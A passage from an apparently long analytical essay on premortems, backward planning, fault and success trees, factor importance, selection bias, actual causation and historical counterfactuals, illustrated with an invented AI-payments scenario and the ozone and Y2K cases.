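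*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports studies with much larger samples, 2,345 people in total. In the main studies, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal. In a pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. Each study compared three of four conditions: a premortem, a preparade, a "preflection" in which people imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, and no exercise. People who did an exercise gave at least two reasons for the imagined outcome. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

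The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with the preparade, and changed the kinds of causes people named. Gandhi and colleagues counted the share of reasons outside a person's control, such as weather or bad luck. People who imagined failure blamed such causes more, while people who imagined success gave relatively more credit to things within their control, such as skill and effort. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution. The groups did not differ in what they did to improve their results.

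Some of this pattern may be accurate. A good fantasy football season takes both judgment and luck, and bad luck alone can ruin one, so losers have more reason than winners to mention luck. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show how much of the blame was mistaken. The work appeared in the Academy of Management's proceedings in 2022 and won an award there. Gandhi (2025) lists no journal article from it in her curriculum vitae. The researchers preregistered the three main studies, recording their plans before they collected the data, which makes the results more credible than those of a typical poster.

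If officials behave like these participants, the authority's staff would attribute a calm 2036 to their own approval rules and a disastrous one to foreign suppliers or criminals. They would probably leave depositors' inertia out of both accounts, because it helps but they do not control it. Missing such factors would be a serious weakness in a method for finding protective processes.

Stanford researcher Hayagreeva Rao and his students ran an experiment with more than 750 new employees of a large software company. Some employees imagined that their first year was over and wrote about why it had been a failure or a success. STVP reports preliminary findings that, a year later, these employees were more likely than a control group to have received a pay raise of over 10%. The reported result combines the two versions, so it doesn't show which worked better. Looking back from an imagined future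 may help people whether they imagine failure or success, but a pay raise doesn't measure how well they foresaw the year.

### Planning backward from a deadline

People in a preparade give only reasons, but a backcast also needs steps and dates. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) tested whether people estimate dates better when they begin at the end. In four experiments, some participants planned a task from its last step back to the present, while others worked forward or received no instruction about direction. All participants then predicted when they would finish.

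In the first experiment, 232 students imagined getting ready for a dinner date at 8 p.m. Backward planners expected to have 31 minutes to spare, compared with 43 for forward planners and 45 for those given no instruction. The pattern was the same for 136 students who planned an imaginary essay and 147 who planned real projects of their own. Averaged over the four experiments, backward planning made predicted finish times 0.39 standard deviations later (Hedges' g), a small to moderate effect. It had almost no effect on how many hours people expected to work. The most likely reason is that backward planners allowed more time for interruptions and competing demands, rather than expecting the task to take more work.

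In the fourth experiment, participants who were recruited online planned projects due in the next two weeks. Of the original 187, 125 later reported when they had finished. The figures below are average days before the deadline.

| Direction of planning | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| No instruction | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

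Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning eliminated the bias by leading people to predict later finishes, without a matching change in when they actually finished. But compared with people who had no instruction, backward planners predicted a finish only 0.18 days later and actually finished 0.85 days earlier, so most of the gap in accuracy between the two groups came from when people finished. The difference in actual finishing times was not statistically significant, and if it was due to chance, some of the gain in accuracy was too.

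It is also unclear why the method works. Wiese and colleagues report that backward planners had more new insights (average effect size 0.39), expected more obstacles (0.33) and listed more steps (0.21), but these averages are probably too high. The effect sizes listed for the fourth experiment are almost identical to those for the first, apparently because of a copying error. The group averages reported for the fourth experiment imply effects of about 0.3 for insights instead of 0.50, and about 0.2 for obstacles instead of 0.43. The discrepancy hardly affects the result for finishing times.

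Anchoring is another possible mechanism. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they consider, and backward planners consider the deadline first. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since their participants went on to plan every step. But if anchoring explains much of the effect, a team might place events late simply because it started from 2045.

### Why explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

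Premortems, preparades and backcasts all ask people to treat an outcome as true and explain it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident that it was true. He argues that people explain or imagine a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how plausibly it fits the evidence, and that any task requiring this assumption is enough to raise confidence.

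Hirt and Markman (1995) describe consistent findings that people who explain how a hypothetical outcome might come about rate it as more likely than people who do not. De Brigard and colleagues, in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, cite several studies in which people who repeatedly imagined a possible future event came to think it more likely. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people explained data that showed either that risk-taking helps firefighters or that it harms them. They still believed the conclusion they had explained even after learning that the data were fake.

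This suggests that a premortem may lower confidence in a plan because explaining a failure makes it seem more likely, whether or not anyone has found a real flaw. By the same reasoning, a preparade should raise confidence. The Michigan Tech students showed no significant rise, but their groups were small, so the question remains open.

In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) looked for a related effect and mostly failed to find it. They had 112 online workers and 166 students read about four psychological studies. Some participants learned the result, some also received an explanation of it, and some learned neither. The explanation barely changed how likely people thought it was that a repeat of the study would give the same result. But the participants who had not learned the result still had to explain why it might have occurred. The experiment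 therefore compared receiving an explanation with inventing one, so it is only weak evidence against the effect Koehler described. Munnich and colleagues suspect they also removed some bias by asking everyone to explain the opposite result.

The usual remedy is to explain a different outcome, and the number of reasons people give seems to matter. Munnich and colleagues recount that Sanna and others asked people in 2002 about a war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to give two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely, while those who had to give ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that it was implausible.

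Klein's instruction to write down every reason for failure could therefore backfire, because a team that struggles to find the last few may end up reassured. Nobody appears to have tested this in a premortem. This effect might help explain why the game developers listed so many dangers and changed so little, though people also dislike cutting their own designs.

### From a team's plan to a whole society

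Nearly all the plans in these experiments were short, and most concerned tasks that the participants would do themselves or knew well. The researchers measured confidence or counted ideas more often than they checked whether the participants were right. How far the findings apply to a judgment about a country in 2036 depends on the effect.

The effect of explanation probably does carry over, since it does not require people to be judging their own plan. The participants who judged the Gurkha war had no part in it. The people at RAND's workshop who spent a day explaining a flourishing 2045 may have left thinking it more likely just because they had explained it.

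The premortem's ability to bring out unspoken knowledge should also carry over, but only if the people who have that knowledge take part. For example, bank clerks may know that the manual payment procedure no longer works but have kept quiet because their managers say it does. A premortem could get them to speak up, but it could not reveal what nobody knows, such as how millions of depositors will behave once agents act for them.

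Self-serving attribution should matter most when people judge their own work. An AI company explaining why its model caused no disaster has the same motive to take credit as a fantasy football player. This is a reason to give the preparade to people who will receive no credit for success, such as outside historians. Long horizons may also change which causes people name. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* describes experiments in which whether people attributed a success or failure to lasting or passing causes depended on how distant it was in time.

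The evidence on accuracy does not apply to the authority. Gallop's panel had a finished project to check against, and the online participants reported their finishing dates within weeks. The authority will have no outcomes to check against until 2036, and then only one country's history. Wiese and colleagues also note that backward planning has not yet been tested in groups.

These exercises could also shift an estimate in the wrong direction. Backward planning led people to predict later completion dates, which helps when they expect to finish too soon. The authority may well be too optimistic about when it will have trained enough staff to run payments by hand, so a later estimate would be safer. But if the exercise also led it to expect the agents later than they actually arrive, it would start training too late. Similarly, a premortem lowers confidence, which doesn't help an authority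 that is already too pessimistic.

The authority could still use both exercises to collect possible causes. It could ask one group to explain the failure and another to explain the success, have everyone write alone, and ask outsiders to judge the reasons without knowing which group wrote them. It should record everyone's estimate of how likely each outcome is before the leader announces an ending, because the announcement will influence later estimates.

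## How success conditions relate to failure conditions

A few rules of logic turn a full account of how a system can fail into a full account of how it can succeed. So if the group explaining failure and the group explaining success both understood the payment system completely, the authority would need only one of their lists. But real groups leave things out, so their lists differ.

### Fault trees and success trees

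Engineers draw such accounts as fault trees, diagrams that put a system's failure at the top and break it down, level by level, into simpler failures. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough for the event above, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls that book the leading technical source on the method.

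A fault tree is a form of backward reasoning because the analyst starts with the outcome. For AI too, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as tracing an unwanted "top event" back to its root causes. Its forward counterpart is an event tree, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as starting from an initiating event, such as a blackout at a nuclear plant, and branching on whether each safety system and operator action works.

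*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses a canal lock in Utrecht as an example. An underwater camera shows migrating fish in front of the lock. Members of the public who watch online can ring a virtual doorbell to alert the operator, who can also watch the camera. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

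A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that makes the system fail. The lock has two: "electricity fails" and "public and operator both fail". A minimal path set, as *BFL* (2022) defines it, is a smallest combination of events that keeps the system working as long as none of them occurs. The lock works if neither the electricity nor the public fails, or if neither the electricity nor the operator fails. A success tree, which has success at the top, shows these combinations.

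A payment system can have the same structure. Suppose a country avoids catastrophe only if its institutions adapt (A), meaning that banks and regulators have trained people with the authority to act when agents misbehave. It also needs defensive software that detects rogue agents (D), coordination with foreign regulators who pass on warnings (C), or both. A is required because an alarm or a warning helps only if someone can act on it. Suppose also that the three factors are independent, with invented probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for D and 0.2 for C. The chance of having at least one of D and C is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, so the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

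De Morgan's laws give the failure tree from the success tree. They state that "not (X and Y)" is equivalent to "not X, or not Y", and that "not (X or Y)" is equivalent to "not X, and not Y". Applied to the example:

- Success = A and (D or C)
- Failure = not [A and (D or C)]
- Failure = (not A) or not (D or C)
- Failure = (not A) or (not D and not C)

The minimal cut sets are therefore "no A" and "neither D nor C". Applying the same laws to the last line gives back the success condition, and multiplying that out gives the minimal path sets, "A and D" and "A and C". To convert the diagram, the analyst only has to replace each event with its opposite and swap the AND and OR gates. Each cut set has a probability of 0.4, and both occur with a probability of 0.16. The probability of failure is therefore 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64, which equals 1 minus the 0.36 probability of success.

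Vesely and colleagues analyzed two valves in parallel, starting once from failure and once from success. At least one valve had to open in each of two phases, and both had to be closed at the end of each phase. Counting single failures gave a failure probability of 8 in 10,000. Adding up the three routes to success gave a reliability of 0.99919997, which implies almost the same failure probability but took much more work. In a complete model, then, starting from success adds no logical content to an analysis of failure.

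One of the two lists can still be much shorter than the other. A small tree in *BFL* has two minimal cut sets of two events each, and four minimal path sets, because the system keeps working if at least one event from each pair does not occur. With ten such pairs, there would be ten minimal ways to fail and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal ways to succeed. If any one of ten separate pairs of safeguards were enough for success, there would instead be ten minimal ways to succeed and 1,024 to fail. A society with many alternative protections may be closer to this second case, and listing the ways it succeeds could then be the shorter description.

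Vesely and colleagues recommend analysing failures because people agree on them more easily than on successes. People may argue about whether a new aircraft is a success if it flies fast but carries less than planned, but hardly anyone will dispute that a crash is a failure. They also think that in practice there are usually more ways to succeed than to fail. Engineers analysing the Minuteman missile covered the whole system with only three fault trees, one for each of three undesired events. The point about agreement is weaker when success means only that no catastrophe occurred and people can still correct harms, though people could still dispute how much ability to correct them is enough.

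### What the model leaves out

Asking what success requires can give a different result from asking what causes failure, because few models of a society are complete. Suppose an analyst draws an event tree that begins with rogue agents attacking a country's banks. The analyst asks whether the defensive software detects them and, if not, whether a foreign regulator sends a warning in time. The chance that neither happens is 0.5 × 0.8, so the analyst reports a failure probability of 0.40. The analyst has assumed that someone will act on an alarm from either source, perhaps because banks have always had staff who do.

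A colleague asks instead what a country would need to get through such an attack, and describes a night-shift clerk who receives the alarm, understands it and has permission to halt transfers. Because this account includes adaptation, the failure probability rises to 0.64. The extra 0.24 is the probability that the software or the warning works but nobody can act on it (0.4 × 0.6).

The first analyst could have reached the same figure by adding a branch for adaptation to the event tree. The country then fails without A (0.40) and succeeds with A and D (0.30). With A but not D, it succeeds if C is present (0.06) and fails otherwise (0.24). The two failure branches again add up to 0.64. Including A in the model improved the estimate, and the direction of reasoning mattered only because it made the colleague think of A.

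Vesely and colleagues show how large such an error can be when the modelled parts are very reliable. If an engineer duplicates components that each fail with probability one in a thousand, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if the engineer has ignored outside events with a probability of one in ten thousand, the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the calculation suggests. A very low figure may mean only that the system will fail in a way nobody considered.

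Reasoning backward from the outcome does not prevent such omissions. In one of the handbook's exercises, a pump fills a tank, and a pressure switch should cut the current to a relay, which then stops the pump. Students often went straight from the burst tank to a faulty pressure switch and missed the relay, whose contacts can stick and keep the pump running whatever the switch does. By the handbook's figures, the relay accounts for 86% of the chance of a burst, so omitting it would cut the estimated chance to about a seventh. The handbook's remedy is to find the immediate cause of each event before looking for more remote ones. Someone writing a success story could apply the same rule by asking what happened just before the transfers stopped.

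Some methods for AI already reason both forward and backward. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces causal chains in both directions to connect capabilities with effects such as societal disruption. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that advanced AI can strain engineering methods developed for bounded, deterministic systems. It cites a 2023 review by Koessler and Schuett, who consider one method of working backward from possible consequences useful when uncertainty is high but poorly suited to non-linear interactions such as competitive dynamics. They also recommend taxonomies of risks to reduce blind spots. A checklist of protective processes might similarly reduce blind spots about what success requires. An analyst whose checklist included "people able to act on alarms" would not need to imagine a good outcome to remember that condition.

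The objection about interactions also applies to the payments example, because a fault tree contains no loops. If banks dismiss the clerks who act on the software's alarms because the software is good, D gradually weakens A. A model with fixed, independent probabilities will miss this whether it starts from success or from failure.

### How much each factor matters

Once the model includes the right factors, an analyst can calculate how much each one matters. In the reliability lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand explains a measure that the mathematician Zygmund Birnbaum proposed in 1969. It is the system's chance of success if a component is certain to work, minus its chance of success if the component is certain to fail.

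The country succeeds with probability 0.6 if it has adaptation (A) and never succeeds without it, so A scores 0.60. If the country has defensive software (D), it needs only A and succeeds with probability 0.6. Without D, it needs both A and C and succeeds with probability 0.12, so D scores 0.48. The country succeeds with probability 0.6 if it has C and 0.30 if it doesn't, so C scores 0.30.

Calculus gives the same numbers. If a is the probability that institutions adapt, d the probability of having the software, and c the probability of coordination, the chance of success is a[1 − (1 − d)(1 − c)]. Its rate of change with respect to d is a(1 − c), or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so raising the chance of having the software by ten percentage points would raise the chance of success by 4.8 points. a(1 − c) is also the probability that institutions adapt but coordination is missing, which is when success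 depends on having the software.

Birnbaum's measure for a factor does not depend on how common that factor already is. A government deciding what to do next would also want to know how common the factor is, since perfecting something that hardly ever fails gains little. Rausand calls the gain from making a component perfect its improvement potential. The table compares this gain with the loss from removing the factor.

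| Factor | Effect of switching from absent to present | Gain from making it certain | Loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (A) | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Defense (D) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Coordination (C) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Making any one of the three certain would raise the chance of success from 0.36 to 0.60. A government that could perfect only one should therefore choose the cheapest, even though A has by far the largest effect when it goes from absent to present. If the government had to abolish one, it should give up coordination, because that would lower the chance of success by only 0.06. The ranking depends on the decision, so a claim that adaptation "matters most" is incomplete unless it specifies the change being considered.

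Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition requires independent components, but real protections often depend on one another. Suppose that only countries with defensive software manage to coordinate, although each factor is as common overall as before. The probability of success is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and abolishing coordination would not lower it, because every country that coordinates also has the software. Extending coordination to countries without the software would still help them. A survey of the successful countries would be misleading, since coordination would appear in 40% of them, compared with 33% when the factors are independent and coordination does raise the probability of success.

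### What is common among successes

The same problem arises for anyone who studies good outcomes by looking for what they share. If the factors are again independent and 1,000 countries match the probabilities above exactly, payments survive in 360 of them. All 360 have adapted, 300 (83%) have the software and 120 (33%) coordinate. Sixty have both the software and coordination, so their payments would still have survived if they had lost one of the two.

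We can add a bystander, B, which has no effect on anything. It could be a yearly conference on AI payments, held by 90% of the countries that adapt and 30% of those that do not. Every successful country has adapted, so 90% of successful countries hold the conference, a larger share than have the software. An official who copied the most common features of successful countries would pay for a conference before buying the software.

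| Factor | Present in successes | Present in failures | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Effect of switching it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (A) | 100% | 37.5% | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Defense (D) | 83% | 31% | 60% | 12% | 0.48 |
| Coordination (C) | 33% | 12.5% | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Conference (B) | 90% | 52.5% | 49% | 11% | 0 |

Sixty countries succeeded without the software, so it is not necessary for success. But a sample of successes cannot show that the software helped. If 83% of all countries had software that did nothing, about 83% of the successes would have it too. Even a factor found in every success, as adaptation is here, may be present in every country, like the banks' annual reports.

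An analyst therefore needs to know how common the factor is among failures, or among all countries. Half of all the countries have the software, so it is 1.67 times as common among successes as overall. Multiplying the overall success rate of 36% by 1.67 gives 60%, the success rate of countries that have the software. Someone who had seen only the successes could not do this calculation, because they would not know the overall success rate or how common the software was in the other countries.

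Selecting only successes also creates correlations between unrelated factors, an effect statisticians call collider bias. Across all 1,000 countries, 20% coordinate, whether or not they have the software. Among the successful countries, all 60 without the software coordinate, because they would have failed otherwise, but only 20% of the 300 with it do. This difference appears only because the failed countries are left out. A historian who studied only the successes might wrongly conclude that countries without the software turned to diplomacy to make up for it, or that the software made the others complacent.

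Studying only failures creates a pattern in the opposite direction. Among the countries that failed, 20% of the 200 with the software coordinated, compared with 9% of the 440 without it. Someone who read only disaster reports might think that buying the software encourages countries to coordinate.

### Conditioning and intervening

Comparing successes with failures corrects some of these errors, but not the one about the conference. Countries that hold it succeed 49% of the time, compared with 11% of the time for countries that don't. This 38-percentage-point gap is larger than the 30-point gap for coordination, which actually helps.

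The success rate among countries that hold a conference comes from conditioning, which means selecting the cases where something happened without changing anything about them. About 82% of the countries with a conference have adapted, compared with 60% of all countries, and this difference explains their better record. An intervention changes the factor itself. Caltais and colleagues define it as fixing one variable in a causal model at a chosen value while leaving the rules for all the others unchanged. If a law forced every country to hold the conference, 60% of them would still adapt and 36% would still succeed. For A, D and C, comparing success rates happens to give the same answer as intervening, because these factors are independent and nothing else in the example influences both them and the outcome.

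Even a full list of minimal cut sets may not be enough to predict what an intervention will do. Caltais and colleagues show that two fault trees with the same cut sets can behave differently as causal models, because the intermediate events in a tree also represent real things that someone can change. In the payments example, one engineer might draw the software and the foreign warnings feeding a single alarm desk, which sends messages to the trained staff. Another might draw two separate routes, each with its own desk and staff from the same trained pool. Both drawings reduce to "A and (D or C)", but closing the single desk would make the country fail, while closing one of the two separate desks would leave the other route open. Caltais and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the tree's structure an advantage, because an intermediate event may occur for a reason the modeller missed.

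An analyst can estimate the effect of the conference without passing a law by comparing countries that are alike in adaptation. Of the 600 countries that adapted, 540 held a conference and 324 of those (60%) succeeded. The other 60 held none and 36 (60%) succeeded. None of the 400 countries that failed to adapt succeeded, with or without a conference. The apparent benefit disappears in this comparison, but an analyst can make it only if the model includes adaptation and they can tell which countries adapted. The analyst who took adaptation for granted and reported a failure probability of 0.40 could not do this, and would probably recommend the conference.

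## Testing what mattered after the event

A comparison of 1,000 countries can show how much defensive software raises the chance of success in general, but not whether the software saved one country's banks on the night rogue agents attacked them. Philosophers call causation in a single event actual causality and the general kind type causality, according to Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

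A retrospective counterfactual, such as "without the software, the agents would have emptied the banks", is a claim about actual causality. The analyst starts from a known outcome, but tests the claim by changing something in the past and reasoning forward from there. Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman (2021), in *Looking backward to the future*, call this kind of exercise recasting and treat it as the counterpart of forecasting.

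### The but-for test

The but-for test treats a factor as having mattered if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where people sue over injuries. Historians use it too. Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) gives the example that the American Civil War would not have happened without slavery. The trained clerk who halts the transfers in the payment system passes the test.

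The but-for test gives odd answers when two protections do the same job. Suppose the software's alarm and a foreign regulator's warning reach the clerk at the same moment, and either would have led her to halt the transfers. By this test neither mattered, because she would still have halted the transfers if one of them had been missing. Yet if both had been missing, the banks would have lost the money. This is overdetermination, in which two or more factors were each enough for the outcome. A common example, which appears in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started.

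In pre-emption, two factors could each have produced the outcome, but one does so before the other can. Suppose the alarm sounds, the clerk halts the transfers, and the warning arrives ten minutes later, still early enough to have saved the banks. Most people would say that the software stopped the attack. Under the but-for test, it didn't, because the warning would have stopped the attack anyway. Philosophers usually illustrate pre-emption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives.

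Such cases should be common in well-protected societies. When a safeguard has a good backup, neither passes the but-for test, so a historian who relied on the test would give the least credit to the most carefully backed-up protections.

### Repairing the test

One repair is to ask whether a factor was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that were all present and together guaranteed the outcome. The factor counts as a cause if the rest of the set would not have been enough. The alarm and the clerk form such a set, and the clerk alone would not have known about the attack, so the alarm counts as a cause. The simultaneous warning counts for the same reason. The yearly conference on AI payments does not count, because any sufficient set that includes it is still sufficient without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*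 (2026) credits the philosopher Sander Beckers with grounding formal definitions of causation in such sets.

The repair needs care in cases of pre-emption, because "warning and clerk" looks like a sufficient set even when the warning came too late to have any effect. The analyst has to describe the events in enough detail to show that the clerk never acted on the warning.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed another repair. They describe a situation with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others, and apply the but-for test while holding some of the variables fixed. In their original version, the analyst can show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle by supposing that Billy didn't throw. Halpern's stricter 2015 modification lets the analyst hold variables fixed only at their actual values.

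When the warning came late, the clerk did not act on it. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the software, nobody halts the transfers, so the software was a cause. The warning was not a cause, because removing it makes no difference whichever facts the analyst holds fixed. The two definitions differ on the simultaneous case. The original definition counts the alarm and the warning each as a cause by itself, while the modified definition counts only the pair as a cause and each one as part of that cause.

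Philosophers have not settled on a definition of causation. Halpern and Pearl revised theirs in 2005 after Hopkins and Pearl found a case where it seemed to give the wrong answer, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in this tradition still violate a principle that a sound theory should satisfy.

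The dispute matters more to a court that has to assign blame than to a government deciding whether to renew the software contract. The government needs to know what would happen without the software, which is the question in the but-for test. But if the government tested each protection separately and cancelled every one that failed the test, it could lose both the software and the warnings, so it should also test them in combination. Levy describes a similar approach by the historian Paul Schroeder, who asked what it would have taken to avoid the First World War and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. One could also ask how many protections would have had to fail before a catastrophe occurred.

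### How often a factor was necessary

An analyst who cannot tell whether a factor was necessary in a particular case may still be able to estimate the probability that it was. This probability, called the probability of necessity, is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred.

In the invented model of 1,000 countries, 120 of the successful countries coordinated with foreign regulators. Sixty of these also had the software and would have succeeded without coordinating, so coordination was necessary in the other 60, or 50%. Of the 300 successful countries with the software, 60 also coordinated, so the software was necessary in the other 240, or 80%.

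The analyst can get the same numbers from success rates by subtracting the rate without the factor from the rate with it, then dividing by the rate with it. For coordination this is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for the software it is (0.60 − 0.12) / 0.60 = 0.80. The shortcut works in these two cases because the factors are independent and never do harm. For the conference, which had no effect, it gives (0.49 − 0.11) / 0.49, or about 0.78, so an analyst who overlooked adaptation would rate the conference almost as highly as the software.

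Details about a single country can change the estimate completely. If all we know is that a country coordinated and succeeded, there is a 50% chance that coordination was necessary. If we then learn that it also had working software, the chance falls to zero, and if we learn that it didn't, the chance rises to 100%.

### Criteria for historical counterfactuals

Anyone explaining a single historical event has few cases to compare. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that analysts with few cases and many variables have to resort to counterfactual argument. This leaves them free to choose whichever alternative history suits them, and Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience" that support an author's politics or favourite theory.

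In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*. The table applies them to an invented claim that the country's banks would have collapsed in 2034 without the 2031 rule that delayed large transfers by AI agents.

| Criterion | What it requires | Question about the delay rule |
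|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify what changes and which outcome would differ | Does "without the rule" mean no delay, or a shorter one? |
| Logical consistency | The assumptions that link the change to the outcome must fit each other and the change | Would banks that had just lost billions have left agents unrestricted? |
| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few well-established facts as possible | Did the rule pass by one vote, or did every party support it? |
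| Theoretical consistency | Agree with well-established theory | Do bank runs spread in the way the argument assumes? |
| Statistical consistency | Agree with well-established statistical patterns | How often have sudden withdrawals of this size become general runs? |
| Projectability | Derive predictions from the assumptions and test them elsewhere | Did countries without a delay have worse runs? |

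A debate about American railways shows how an argument can fail the criterion of logical consistency. The economist Robert Fogel claimed that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. He supported this by suggesting that inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine earlier. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early should also predict railways, which the counterfactual has removed. Virmajoki disagrees with part of this criterion. He thinks an analyst may simply remove the railways, without supposing a world in which people had some reason not to build them.

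The minimal-rewrite rule favours events that nearly went the other way. Levy's examples include the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which could easily have failed, and the 2000 US presidential election, which Al Gore lost by a few disputed ballots in Florida. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much worse starting point for asking whether the Cold War would have happened, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed much else. *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* explains the rule as a way to avoid stories about systems whose parts cannot change separately.

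Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, finds many of the proposed criteria unrealistic and too restrictive, and offers eight of his own. Virmajoki points out that a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause. For example, we know that a bacterial culture that doubles every hour would have reached 16,000 cells if it had contained 8,000 an hour earlier, even though it could not have contained that many then. He accepts the rule against far-fetched changes as practical advice, since historians have little to compare such changes with.

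Levy adds that people may respond to the change in ways that return history to its original course. He cites Frank Harvey's argument that Gore, as president, would probably have gone to war in Iraq too. Without the delay rule, banks frightened by the losses of 2031 might have imposed delays of their own. Anyone asking what would have happened without a protection therefore has to consider what people would have put in its place. That response is also the main uncertainty in one of the best-studied cases of an averted disaster.

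### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and production largely stopped.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3% a year. Their computer model combined atmospheric chemistry, radiation and the movement of air, so that a change in one could affect the others.

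In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe losses over the poles last all year instead of returning each season. In the lower stratosphere above the tropics, ozone stays roughly constant until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. As the region cools, it begins to lose ozone through the chemical processes that cause the Antarctic hole. An observer measuring ozone there in 2050 would have seen little sign of the coming collapse. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer.

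A later simulation, published in 2015, covered a shorter period and used the weather that actually occurred. It found that without the controls, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2011. This counterfactual is more cautious because it doesn't make assumptions about weather or emissions decades ahead.

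These simulations are strong evidence that continued emissions would have done enormous damage. They do well on Tetlock and Belkin's last criterion, since scientists had tested the chemistry in laboratories and in the atmosphere, independently of any claim about the treaty.

The simulations provide much less evidence about the treaty itself. Newman and colleagues chose the 3% growth rate as an input, so their model could not test whether companies would have kept expanding production. Over 40 years, 3% growth multiplies annual production by about 3.3, compared with 1.5 for 1% growth. The scenario also removes every regulation, including national ones. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Protocol, so a world without the treaty would still have had some controls. Consumers might also have turned away from CFCs, or companies might have found cheaper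 substitutes. But a company had little reason to pay for substitutes while its rivals could keep selling CFCs.

Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that continued growth would have devastated the ozone layer, but only 60% sure that production would have kept growing without the treaty. The analyst should then be about 57% sure that the treaty prevented devastation by this route (0.95 × 0.60). Better atmospheric models could raise this figure to at most 60%. Raising it further would require evidence about what companies would have done, such as their investment plans from before 1987. The answer also depends on timing. If companies would have switched anyway, but fifteen years later, the treaty was not necessary for the switch but still prevented the damage from fifteen more years of emissions.

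### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of failures in payrolls, lifts and air navigation. Organisations checked and rewrote millions of lines of code and replaced equipment worth billions of dollars. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. In the first hour of the new year, the most serious failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

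Supporters of the repairs saw this calm as proof that the money had been well spent, as The Canberra Times reported in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Quiggin, an economist who had published his doubts in 1999, thinks most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He argues that most organisations could have waited for programs to fail before fixing them.

His main evidence is that countries that did little also had few problems. *Rankin On Thursday*, a commentary from January 2000, already mentions sceptics who pointed to Italy, the former Soviet bloc and poorer countries. Italy's Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy and other European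 countries that had done little had no noticeable computer failures, and small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem reopened with few difficulties.

One reply is that these countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this may be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, because old mainframe programs were the original source of the problem.

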